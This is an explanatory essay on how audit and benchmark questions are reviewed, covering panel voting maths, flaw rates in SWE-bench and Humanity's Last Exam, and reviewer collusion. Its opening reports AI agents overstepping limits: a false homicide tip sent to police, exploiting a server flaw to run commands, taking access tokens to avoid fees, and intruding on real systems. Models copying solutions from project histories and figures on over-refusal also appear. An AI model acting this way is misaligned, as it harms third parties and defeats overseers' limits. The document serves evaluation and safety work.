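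In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions."

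The police later found the tip marked as spam in the website's records and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic discovered it only on September 28, ten weeks after the event, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

A reviewer could read that task carefully and see nothing wrong, because the danger came from the page the model happened to reach. The task mentions no police, crime or deception, and its list of forbidden actions makes it look cautious.

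In another case, the danger depended on a tool that wasn't working. Claude Mythos Preview needed a public tool hosted by a university for a scientific analysis, but couldn't use it. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, had the script return its own code, found a flaw in that code and used the flaw to run commands on the server. If the tool had been working on the day of the review, a reviewer who tried the task would have finished it without incident.

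Even a pure knowledge question can lead to this. Junghwan Park's detailed Korean summary of Anthropic's report (2026), written for the developers' forum PyTorchKR, lists the tests in which each kind of behaviour appeared. Getting around tokens and fees appeared in Humanity's Last Exam and in internal use. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from the settings file of a local government's online property map and used them to query the map's server directly. The other reported case arose during a researcher's project, so the map case probably came from the exam. Academics checking that question would have been thinking about its answer, and a model without internet access could only have answered it.

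The wording can also be false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier and more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. According to the instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, which would have reassured someone who read nothing else. But a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

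Rare behaviour is another reason to look beyond the text. Anthropic runs each task hundreds or thousands of times because a model does it slightly differently each time. If a harmful action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring on each run, the chance that it occurs at least once in 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A reviewer who tries the task once, or imagines how a sensible person would do it, will almost certainly miss the harmful action.

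Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It had already built a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and suspicious ones, to detect attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Searching the records afterwards is less dependable. The first search for the security incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set containing a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

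Cutting the connection is a problem for tests of web research, which are hard to imitate offline. Developers normally run the public tests on the live internet, so a score from an offline copy may not be comparable with other developers' scores.

Park reports that Anthropic thinks some of the failures might not have happened if the tasks had clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. But people give agents vague tasks every day, so the company also relies on training and classifiers. For agent tasks, a committee needs at least one reviewer who can inspect the environment to see which addresses the agent can reach, which passwords or tokens it can find, and what happens when a tool fails. That reviewer should also read records of trial runs on a closed network.

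### When few reviewers can recognise the hazard

Suppose that one reviewer in five can recognise a certain hazard and that the other four see an ordinary laboratory or programming question. In a random panel of five from a large pool, the chance that at least three members can recognise it is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 5.8%

If each of five reviewers independently has a 20% chance of understanding a question, the chance that at least one understands it is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67.2%. Under majority rule, the other reviewers would usually outvote those who did.

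| Panel size | Majority can recognise it (1 in 5 of the pool) | At least one can (1 in 5) | At least one can (1 in 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.4% | 48.8% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 67.2% | 22.6% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 86.6% | 37.0% |

Larger panels do worse under majority rule when most reviewers miss the hazard, because Condorcet's theorem reverses when reviewers are usually wrong. Under a veto rule, larger panels do better, but they improve slowly as members are added. For 95% of panels to include someone who recognises the hazard, each panel would need 14 members if one person in five can recognise it, and 59 if only one in twenty can. Finding out who these people are and sending them the question takes much less work.

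Specialists also make mistakes, and other reviewers sometimes raise false alarms. In a hypothetical example, 20 of 1,000 questions are hazardous. Each specialist flags 90% of the hazardous questions and 10% of the harmless ones. Other reviewers flag 10% of both kinds because they can't tell them apart. Specialists make up a fifth of the pool, and all errors are independent.

| Who can block a question | Hazardous questions blocked (of 20) | Harmless questions blocked (of 980) |
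|---|---|---|
| Majority of five random reviewers | 2 | 8 |
| Majority of five, with one seat reserved for a specialist | 5 | 8 |
| Any one of five random reviewers | 16 | 401 |
| One specialist | 18 | 98 |
| Either of two specialists | 20 | 186 |
| Two specialists who must agree | 16 | 10 |

Reserving a seat for a specialist does little good if the specialist has only one vote in five. Letting any member veto a question stops most of the hazardous ones, but it also blocks two fifths of the harmless ones, mostly because members who don't understand the hazard can use the veto too.

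This favours a separate safety review, in which specialists judge only whether a question is dangerous and the ordinary panel judges whether it is sound. Requiring two specialists to agree before a question is rejected stops as many hazards as the five-person veto, but rejects 10 harmless questions instead of 401. It also takes less time, because the second specialist reads only the 116 questions the first flagged.

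Whether one specialist's objection should be enough to block a question depends on how much harm the question could do. Compared with relying on one specialist, letting either of two block a question stops about 1.8 more hazardous questions and loses about 88 more harmless ones. Requiring both to agree has the opposite effect, by the same amounts. So if letting a hazardous question through does more than about 49 times as much harm as losing a harmless one, either specialist should be able to block a question. Below that ratio, both should have to agree. The ratio is surely far above 49 for instructions that could help someone cause mass casualties, and probably below 49 for a rude joke.

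These figures hold only if specialists err independently, and people with the same training may not. Two virologists could both miss a computer-security hazard, so the organiser needs specialists in different dangers and someone to send each question to the right ones.

### The case against a safety veto

An audit often needs the questions that a cautious reviewer would remove. Expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on VCT questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, scored 43.8%. In 2026 SecureBio reported that an unreleased model had scored higher on VCT than any other model it had tested. If a committee had rejected every question on practical work with viruses, nobody would have learned this from the test, and developers would have had less reason to add safeguards.

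AI models offer a comparison, because developers also train them to refuse dangerous requests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* states that Reflection's model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests but fails to comply with 18.5% of harmless ones. In biology, LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* argues that a refuse-first approach disrupts legitimate research. Human specialists may distinguish dangerous questions from harmless ones better than a model, but they have a similar incentive to be cautious. They risk blame if they approve a dangerous question, while hardly anyone notices when they reject a useful one.

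Restricting a question instead of discarding it avoids much of this loss. The organiser can move blocked questions to a closed set, as SecureBio does with its non-public tests, and let a small group run them in a secure environment. A false alarm then makes a question less open and less convenient to use, but the question is still available, so it is more reasonable to act on a single objection. Some material, such as abuse images or working instructions for a weapon, should still not be passed on, even to the small group.

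A veto also gives one person power over a whole topic. Suppose a field has three specialists, and one of them objects to every question about how diseases spread. If one specialist chosen at random judges each question, the objector blocks a third of the topic. If two specialists judge each question and either can block it, the share rises to two thirds, because two of the three possible pairs include the objector. If both must object to block a question, the objector can block nothing alone. An organiser who prefers to let either specialist block a question can compare how often each specialist objects on each topic, and send disputed questions to an outside specialist who reads the written reasons.

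## How many flawed questions do real panels let through?

The best evidence of how much reviewers miss comes from tests that were checked again after people had approved them, such as Humanity's Last Exam and the programming test SWE-bench Verified. A later audit of another programming test, SWE-bench Pro, compared how people and AI agents judged the same tasks. All three tests are close but imperfect comparisons for machine-written questions, which may have different faults. The exam's questions came from people, and the programming tasks came from the public records of software projects, not from models.

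### Three developers with a veto

SWE-bench, released in 2023, contains real bug reports and requests from 12 open-source Python projects. An AI model gets a report and the code as it stood before a developer resolved the issue, and has to change the code to resolve it. The change must pass hidden tests. These tests come from the developer's own solution, so a change can fail because it lacks something the report doesn't mention. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user had reported that a function ignored one of its settings. To pass, a solution had to issue a warning in the exact words the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

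OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers with Python experience screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Candidates first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers then judged each task separately. They rated from 0 to 3 how vague the issue report was and how likely the hidden tests were to fail a correct solution, and they could also report any other major problem. Any one of the three could veto a task by giving it a rating of 2 or 3.

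At least one developer found the report too vague in 38.3% of tasks and the tests unfair in 61.1%. Many tasks had both problems, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% in total, or about 1,160 tasks. It said the filter was probably "overzealous". OpenAI kept 500 of the roughly 539 remaining tasks. It included as many as possible that would take a developer more than an hour and chose the rest at random.

GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, scored 16% on the original test and 33.2% on the new one. Some of that increase came from an easier mix of tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the developers had removed many broken tasks as well as hard ones.

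### The second look

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), written for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are still flawed. Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 tasks that all five of the best systems had failed, judged 14 to be invalid and extrapolated from there. They were confident that the rate was low largely because each task had received three independent reviews.

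OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gave a much worse figure. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team verified every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. In 26, the tests checked for behaviour the task description didn't mention. The remaining 7 had various other faults.

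Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the whole test, and the flawed share is higher if any of the 362 tasks that the engineers didn't examine are also flawed. The two estimates differ mainly because reviewers found flaws in different shares of the tasks they examined. If 35% of the 138 tasks had been flawed, as in Brand and Denain's sample, the total would have been 48 tasks, or about 10% of the test. Brand and Denain say that they judged strictly to get an upper bound, so a laxer standard on their side is unlikely to explain the difference, and having more reviewers per task may explain it better.

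If nobody could fairly pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Some models passed flawed tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to do the same.

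### How often did each reviewer miss a flaw?

The two reviews together allow a rough estimate of the original developers' miss rate. If 16.4% of the 539 surviving tasks were flawed, about 88 flawed tasks got past their panels. Suppose first that all 1,160 discarded tasks really were flawed. There were then 1,248 flawed tasks to begin with, and the panels let through 88 / 1,248 = 7.1% of them. If each of a panel's three reviewers misses a share *m* of flaws and their errors are independent, the veto rule gives

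*m*³ = 0.071

so *m* is about 41%. If only half of the discarded tasks were really flawed, the same 88 survivors came from a total of 668, and *m* is about 51%.

GPT-4o's scores suggest which figure is closer to the truth. The kept tasks made up 31.7% of the original test, and GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them, which gave it 10.5 of the 16 points it scored on that test. The other 5.5 points came from the discarded 68.3%, so it solved about 8% of those tasks. If it solved sound tasks at the same rate in both groups, about 24% of the discarded tasks were sound. This is a rough estimate, because the discarded tasks were harder on average and a model can occasionally pass a flawed task by luck or from memory.

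| Discarded tasks that were really flawed | Flaws that got past the panel | Flaws each reviewer missed | Sound tasks each reviewer rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7% | 41% | 0% |
| 76% | 9% | 45% | 15% |
| Half | 13% | 51% | 24% |

The most important assumption behind the last two columns is that reviewers' errors are independent. If the three reviewers of a task always missed the same flaws, each reviewer in the middle row missed only 9%, and the second and third added nothing. A single reviewer's true miss rate is probably between 9% and 45%. OpenAI published the individual ratings, so researchers could measure how often reviewers objected to the same tasks.

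The estimate also assumes that both groups of reviewers applied the same standard. If the 2026 engineers were stricter, and half of the flaws they found would have been acceptable under the 2024 standard, *m* in the middle row falls from 45% to 36%. It falls by only a fifth because it is a cube root. Flaws among the 362 unexamined tasks would raise *m*. The final 500 were also not a random sample of the survivors, but OpenAI left out only about 39 tasks, so this could shift the estimate by at most about five points.

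By this estimate, the veto rule worked well, stopping about nine in ten flawed tasks. At least a sixth of the tasks in the final test were still flawed because more than half of the candidates were flawed to begin with. Majority rule would have done much worse. Assuming the middle row's error rates and independent errors, it would have kept about 1,100 tasks, 38% of them flawed.

### Five engineers, and a withdrawn recommendation

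When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The data company Scale AI built this test, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

An independent critic published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* the next day, after checking 100 randomly chosen tasks with help from Claude. The most common problem was tests that were too lenient. One task asked for a website to let people register with an invitation and no e-mail address, but every test supplied an e-mail address. In another task, a correct solution would fail because the original developers had made an "is not one of" check behave exactly like "is one of", and their tests contained the same mistake. Someone who audited the full set later commented that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

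In mid-June 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI published its audit later.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter first checked the instructions, the hidden tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Five trained engineers then reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before they saw the filter's analysis and passing disagreements on for further investigation. They judged 249 tasks, or 34.1% of the test, to be broken. In a parallel review, AI agents investigated the same 286 tasks and a researcher made the final decision on each, judging 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the test, to be broken.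 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The faults could be tiny. In one task, The Decoder notes, the description called for a single space where the hidden test expected two.

Many of the flaws that the engineers saw and the agents missed were tests that were too lenient. Incomplete tests were the engineers' most common complaint about 9.4% of the benchmark's questions, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

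The engineers may have been a little too ready to find fault, because every task they saw had already failed a filter. Mixing in some unflagged tasks would have shown how large this effect was and how many flaws the filter missed among the other 445 tasks. The engineers' 34.1% is calculated as if all 445 were sound, so the true share of flawed tasks could be higher.

### Thirteen thousand submissions

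Humanity's Last Exam was harder to review, because its questions covered more than a hundred subjects and often came from the contributors' own research. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that leading models would get wrong. About 13,000 questions succeeded and went to human reviewers, who narrowed them down to about 6,000 candidates. The published exam has 2,500 questions, and the organisers also kept a private set.

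All the reviewers had graduate degrees, and they chose which questions in their field to review. In the first round, each question got one to three reviews, mainly to help its writer improve it. In the second round, organisers and expert reviewers approved the better questions. Phan and colleagues' published instructions limited reviewers to five minutes for checking a rationale. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that reviewers concentrated instead on whether a question followed the guidelines.

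Before releasing the exam, the organisers recruited students from top US universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. The students, the question writers and the organisers discussed each apparent error until they agreed. The organisers then removed or revised questions with similar problems and repeated the exercise on another 200. They finally estimated that experts would dispute 15.4% of the public set. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way.

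FutureHouse, the critic of the oganesson question, reported a much higher figure for chemistry and biology. Using human reviewers and AI searches of the literature, it concluded that published research contradicts about 29% of the answers, according to The Decoder's 2025 article *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The organisers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found that experts disputed about 18% of answers, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count an answer as disputed.

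Most of the gap between the organisers and FutureHouse may therefore come from how they counted objections. The organisers argue that one expert can easily be wrong about such questions. In several cases, one reviewer knew of an important fact or a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others had doubted. If every question in the 18% is also in the 25%, then 28% of the questions that at least one expert disputed turned out to be acceptable, and a veto rule would have discarded them. However, the question writers took part in the organisers' discussions and had a reason to defend their questions.

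### HLE-Verified

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) was the most thorough check and covered all 2,500 questions. The researchers, from Alibaba, had outside specialists judge each question's wording, answer and rationale separately. Several models also tried each question eight times, and the project's own experts made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged.

For questions that looked repairable, two teams of specialists independently proposed corrections, and the project's experts chose one or combined them. This produced 1,143 repaired questions. The other 689 remained undecided because settling them would have required unusual assumptions, outside sources or expertise that the project lacked.

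Some of the 1,143 repaired questions needed a correction only to the rationale, which doesn't affect a model's score. To estimate how many had faults that do affect scores, we can use Zhai and colleagues' tests of eight models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. They tabulated the results for seven. Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.94 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, and 7.78 points over the full set. The unchanged questions should have contributed nothing to the gain, so the changed ones must have made up about 7.78 / 29.94 = 26% of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

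| Who checked | Questions covered | Share disputed or corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Exam's organisers | Sample of the public set | 15.4% |
| Exam's organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | 18% (25% if one dissenter is enough) |
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology | 29% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All text-only questions | About 26%, with others undecided |

Some of the 26% had only formatting errors, such as a garbled symbol, though these can change a formula's meaning. The repairs may also contain errors. The experts used models' answers to help find and correct faults, so the new answers may agree with models slightly too often, which would inflate the gains. But the models' accuracy on the changed questions rose from 8–20% to 43–52%, which would be hard to explain if most of the old answers had been right.

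One correction shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as an error. In speculative decoding, one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was at what rate the second model should accept the draft if both are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. An engineer who had watched the technique run might still prefer the original answer.

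### Why didn't the extra reviewers help more?

OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* clearly warned SWE-bench Verified's reviewers about the most common fault, which is tests that depend on a function name the task description doesn't mention. Yet the reviewers approved a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, whose tests load a function called "get_annotation". The description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses a different one fails at once.

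The reviewers may have missed some flaws because the instructions told them to study the original developer's solution before judging whether the report was clear. Someone who has just seen the solution can more easily fill in details missing from the report. The reviewers also had to imagine what other solutions a competent programmer might write, but the instructions didn't ask them to write one and run the tests on it. The engineers who did the second review had a good hint that something might be wrong, because a strong model had repeatedly failed the tasks they were checking. All three original reviewers had the same disadvantages, so a fourth would probably have missed many of the same flaws.

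The form had a question about tests that might reject correct solutions, but none about tests that accept wrong ones. A reviewer who noticed a test that was too lenient could report it only under "other issues". The second review was unlikely to find lenient tests either, because it covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with, and a lenient test makes a task easier to pass. If lenient tests were as common among the 362 unexamined tasks as the engineers found them to be in SWE-bench Pro, another 34 tasks would be faulty, raising the total share from 16% to 23%.

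Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam mainly lacked time. A second reviewer with five minutes can check little more of the chemistry than the first. By solving the questions rather than just reading them, the students found errors that the reviewers had missed. Letting reviewers choose their questions may have made matters worse if the most obscure ones got only one review each. The organisers have not published error rates by number of reviews, which would show whether a second or third reviewer made any difference.

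### Hard questions are more often wrong questions

The exam's difficulty filter also filled the reviewers' pile with errors, because it removed many sound questions but hardly any with wrong keys. If *e* is the share of wrong keys among all questions written and *a* is the share of sound questions that the models can answer, the share of wrong keys among the questions that get through is

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*) × (1 − *a*))

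For Humanity's Last Exam, 13,000 of 70,000 attempts got through the filter. If every question with a wrong answer key passed, the filter made wrong keys 5.4 times as common. Zhai and colleagues apparently corrected 26% of the questions in the finished exam. If the same share of the questions reviewers saw were flawed, that would be 3,380 questions, or 4.8% of the attempts. Contributors could therefore have been right 95% of the time and still have produced an exam with a quarter of its questions flawed, if the reviewers removed sound and flawed questions in equal proportion.

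The 70,000 attempts include repeated tries at the same question. The organisers encouraged writers to change a question when a model got the right answer by faulty reasoning, and each change could have made the question ambiguous.

The problem gets worse as models answer more of the sound questions correctly. The table shows this for a set of questions in which 5% have wrong answer keys. The last column adds a panel of three reviewers, any of whom can veto a question. Each reviewer misses 45% of flaws and rejects 15% of sound questions, as in the middle estimate for SWE-bench Verified.

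| Sound questions that models can answer | Wrong keys among questions that pass the filter | Wrong keys after the panel |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 21% | 4% |
| 95% | 51% | 13% |
| 99% | 84% | 44% |

The same panel produces an almost clean test in the first row and a nearly useless one in the last. Putting the panel before the filter wouldn't change the final shares, because each question would still have to pass both, but the reviewers would have many more questions to read.

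Re-audits that start from a model's failures benefit from the same effect. The 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified made up at least 16% of the test but 59% of the tasks that o3 struggled with, so OpenAI's engineers could find them by reading little more than a quarter of the test. An organiser with a limited budget could send the questions that every model fails to people who have time to solve them from scratch, and give the rest a quicker review.

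## How can reviewers collude, and what stops them?

The panels in those tests seem to have failed because reviewers rushed and lacked information, rather than because they were dishonest. But once verdicts affect money or reputations, some reviewers may approve bad questions on purpose.

Several kinds of people could profit from collusion. A developer might want the test to include questions that its own model has memorised. If the model has memorised 50 of 1,000 questions and a rival model answers 60% of those 50 correctly, the developer gains 2 percentage points on the rival, which can decide first place. A proposer who earns a fee for each accepted question wants even the flawed ones accepted. Reviewers who also write questions can trade favourable votes. Someone who wants to leak the test can vote honestly and only needs to get onto panels and copy the questions.

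### Resubmitting until a friendly panel comes up

With 20 colluders in a pool of 100, a random draw gives them a majority on 5.3% of panels of five. But a proposer who may resubmit a rejected question gets a new panel each time. The chance of at least one friendly panel in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − 0.053)^*n*

which is 24% after five tries and 51% after 13.

Honest mistakes make resubmission even more likely to succeed. If each honest reviewer overlooks a certain flaw 30% of the time, a panel of five with no colluders accepts the question 16% of the time. A proposer with no accomplices then has an even chance of acceptance within four tries. With the 20 colluders, the chance is 63% within two tries.

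The simplest remedy is to limit resubmissions. If the organiser allows one, the colluders' chance of a majority on either of the two panels is about 10%. But a strict limit also hurts honest proposers, who should be able to repair a question and submit it again.

The organiser can also add each new panel's votes to the earlier ones and accept the question only if more than half of all the votes are in favour. A question that lost its first vote by four to one would then need all five votes from the next panel. If honest reviewers always reject the question, the 20 colluders have about a 5.6% chance of getting it through, however often they try. A question that has really changed should start without the old votes, so someone has to check that the repair is more than a rewording.

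The organiser also has to recognise resubmitted questions, even if the proposer has used a language model to reword them or submitted them from another account. Comparing questions by meaning and checking proposers' identities would help. Charging a fee for each submission can deter colluders even when the organiser doesn't recognise a resubmitted question. They need about 19 tries on average, so the attack is profitable only if an accepted question is worth more than about 19 fees.

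Appeals can go to a larger panel. The 20 colluders have a 1.5% chance of a majority on a panel of nine. If a case goes to a panel of five and then to a panel of nine on appeal, they have a 6.7% chance of a majority on at least one of the two. With 40 colluders, that chance is 49%.

### Trading favours

Scientific peer review has the best-documented cases of reviewers trading favours. By 2021, the chairs of one AI conference had documented a ring whose members told each other the titles of their anonymous papers, hid their conflicts of interest, bid to review each other's work and praised it. Some members bid from duplicate accounts, and some sent threatening e-mails to honest reviewers whose names they had discovered. Other researchers have invented reviewers and tried to review their own papers under those names.

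Reviewers no longer need to know each other to collude. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes public posts on WhatsApp, Telegram and X in which reviewers look for strangers willing to trade bids and high scores. Xing and Brian ask why such a deal would hold, since either side could break it.

Suppose Ana and Ben meet through such a post. One of them has to reveal which anonymous paper is theirs, and the other may be collecting evidence. Each is then supposed to bid for the other's paper, but neither can see whether the other did. If Ana gets Ben's paper, writing a flattering review takes effort and might get her punished. It also doesn't affect what Ben writes about her paper, so if she is selfish, she writes an honest review. Ben can work this out in advance, so he has no reason to bid, and neither of them has a reason to answer the post, however much a publication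 is worth.

Xing and Brian's explanation for why people trade anyway is repetition. Authors see the reviews of their own papers, major conferences have deadlines every two or three months, and the online group remembers who returned a favour. In their model, the deal holds if the weight that a colluder gives to the next round, between 0 and 1, is at least

(*k* + *c*)/*b* + *h*/(*r* × *b*)

where *b* is the value of one inflated review, *k* the expected penalty for writing one, *c* the effort it takes, *h* the cost of using up a bid, and *r* the chance that the bid succeeds. With *b* = 10, *k* = 1, *c* = 2, *h* = 0.5 and *r* = 50%, the threshold is 0.4. If the paper's own author drafts the review, *c* falls to 0 and the threshold to 0.2, so more pairs can sustain the deal. If random assignment lowers *r* to 10% instead, the threshold rises to 0.8.

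The formula makes collusion look somewhat easier than it is, because it averages the cost of a false review over rounds in which colluders don't have to write one. Ana faces the full cost once she has Ben's paper. Accounting for this raises the threshold in the first example from 0.4 to 0.5.

Xing and Brian also simulated a conference with 6,000 papers. A two-person deal raised a participant's chance of acceptance from 25.0% to 28.2%. When one reviewer in twenty colluded and used the strongest tactics, 70 papers by honest participants were displaced, but the average quality of accepted papers hardly changed because the replacements were nearly as good. No detector scored above 0.32 on a scale where 1 means flagging every colluder and no one else.

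Random assignment cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 67% to 31%, and honest reviewers still matched their papers 96.8% as well as before. Colluders also found it harder to police each other, because a partner who didn't get the paper may have been unlucky or may never have bid on it. In the simulation, partners had to tolerate seven failures in a row to keep the risk of dropping a loyal partner below 10%, but the threat of ending the deal deterred cheating only if they acted on it after five or fewer. These results depend on guesses about the value of a publication and the size of penalties, and no conference releases the bids needed to test them directly.

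For its 2027 conference, AAAI has barred two authors who bid for each other's papers from reviewing each other. It also heavily penalises other reciprocal assignments and audits any that remain. In Xing and Brian's simulation, a similar ban reduced the success rate of simple colluding pairs only from 31% to 26%. The ban blocks a deal only when both partners would get each other's papers in the same round, so a ring of three avoids it.

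Two reviewers who agree to accept each other's questions gain very little if the committee doesn't let members bid on what they review. Suppose they belong to a pool of 200, and one submits 100 flawed questions to random panels of five. The partner sits on about 2.5 of those panels. The partner's dishonest vote changes the result only if the partner would otherwise have rejected the question and the other four votes are split evenly. If honest reviewers overlook the flaws 30% of the time, the deal gets about half an extra question accepted on average. A larger ring would gain more. It might also be more stable than one at a conference, because members of a busy committee have far more chances to return favours and punish anyone who breaks the deal.

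If the committee accepts only a fixed number of questions, reviewers can also help their own questions by rejecting everyone else's. To prevent this, the organiser can split the pool into two halves, have each half judge the other's questions, and accept the same number from each. A reviewer's votes then can't affect the chances of their own questions, though people in different halves can still trade votes.

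### When reviewers' names leak

On November 27, 2025, ICLR learned that a bug in the OpenReview website could reveal the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs (the senior people who recommend decisions). Attackers had copied the details of more than 10,000 papers, 45% of the conference's total, and were circulating them. The organisers soon heard that authors and reviewers had tried to collude. They also found that outsiders had harassed several reviewers and offered them bribes. According to some reports, people may have been using the bug since November 11.

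The organisers froze the discussions, gave every paper a new area chair, and restored all reviews and scores to their pre-discussion state. In March 2026, ICLR reported that it had banned community members who took part in collusion, threats or harassment, and rejected their papers. Many of the cases came from people outside the community. Acceptances followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years, which the organisers took as a sign that their response had worked. That similarity is weak evidence if collusion changes averages as little as it did in Xing and Brian's simulation.

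The same leak affected ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for conferences on language technology. It replaced the exposed senior reviewers of nine papers as a precaution, according to the *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage*. For the next few cycles, resubmitted papers will get new reviewers if the earlier reviewers' names leaked. An audit committee that keeps a record of its verdicts could similarly keep the votes cast before a leak and draw new people for later ones.

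The questions can also leak. HotCRP's *Security notice 202601* (2026) reports that an attacker used a flaw in its review website to download about 500 confidential papers submitted to a computer-security conference. A leaked paper keeps most of its value, but an organiser would have to replace leaked audit questions.

### PeerBench

Showing reviewers only part of a test can limit leaks. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for PeerBench, a platform where outside contributors write tests for AI models. PeerBench has a working prototype.

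A contributor writes a private set of questions and a program that scores the answers. PeerBench records a commitment, a short code calculated from both, which will later show whether anyone has changed them. Each registered model then takes the test once. The server randomly assigns at least three reviewers, who see small random portions of the test in a form that is hard to copy, such as images. They check the portions against the commitment, rerun the scoring program and rate the test's quality as −1, 0, 1 or 2. When the test retires, PeerBench publishes the whole test with the models' answers and the reviews, so anyone can look for faults.

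The average rating *q*, in which reviewers with better reputations count for more, helps determine how much the test contributes to a model's score. Its weight is

0.7 × *q* + 0.3 × (the contributor's reputation / 100, up to a maximum of 2)

or zero if the result is negative. A test rated 0 still gets a weight of 0.6 if its contributor has a reputation of 200, compared with a maximum of 2. Contributors build up reputation by adding good tests, so someone could earn it honestly and then use it to slip in a poor one.

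Showing each reviewer only a small portion of the test limits how much one reviewer can leak, though they can still photograph the screen with a phone. Small portions also make rare flaws hard to find. A reviewer who sees 20 random questions from a large test has a 12% chance of missing every flawed question if 10% are flawed, but 67% if only 2% are. A dishonest contributor could hide a few questions that favour one model and expect most reviewers never to see them.

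A reviewer's reputation is the correlation between their ratings and the final consensus, so a reviewer can overrate a few tests by an accomplice and still have a high reputation. Suppose a reviewer rates 48 tests, 12 of which deserve each of the four ratings. The reviewer matches the consensus on all of them except two worthless tests by an accomplice, which get the top rating. If the consensus on those two stays at −1, the correlation is still 0.86. Correlation also doesn't detect general leniency, because someone who gives 1 where others give 0, and 2 where others give 1, has a perfect correlation with them.

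Reviewers can also see each other's reviews of the same test, so the easiest way to earn a good reputation is to wait for other reviews and copy them. Wohnig and colleagues call for a game-theoretic analysis of the design's security but do not provide one.

### Why paying for agreement rewards guessing

Wohnig and colleagues also suggest that reviewers put down deposits, which they lose if they systematically deviate from the consensus. Paying people to agree can make honest reviewers vote against their own judgement, even without collusion.

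Suppose, as before, that reviewers catch 70% of flaws and pass 90% of sound questions, and that a tenth of the questions are flawed. If a reviewer sees what looks like a flaw, a colleague will reject the same question only 36% of the time, partly because many apparent flaws aren't real. If the organiser pays 1 for matching a colleague, the reviewer earns more by not reporting the flaw, since accepting the question earns 0.64 on average and rejecting it earns 0.36.

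Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, changes the payments so that a reviewer earns the most by voting honestly when the others do too. It scores each vote by how well that vote helps to predict a colleague's. A simple version pays more for matching a colleague's vote when the verdict is rare. These reviewers reject 16% of questions, so the organiser pays 1/0.16 = 6.25 for a matching rejection and 1/0.84 = 1.19 for a matching acceptance. The table shows a reviewer's average pay under both rules.

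| What the reviewer saw | Vote | Pay of 1 for any match | More pay for rarer matches |
|---|---|---|---|
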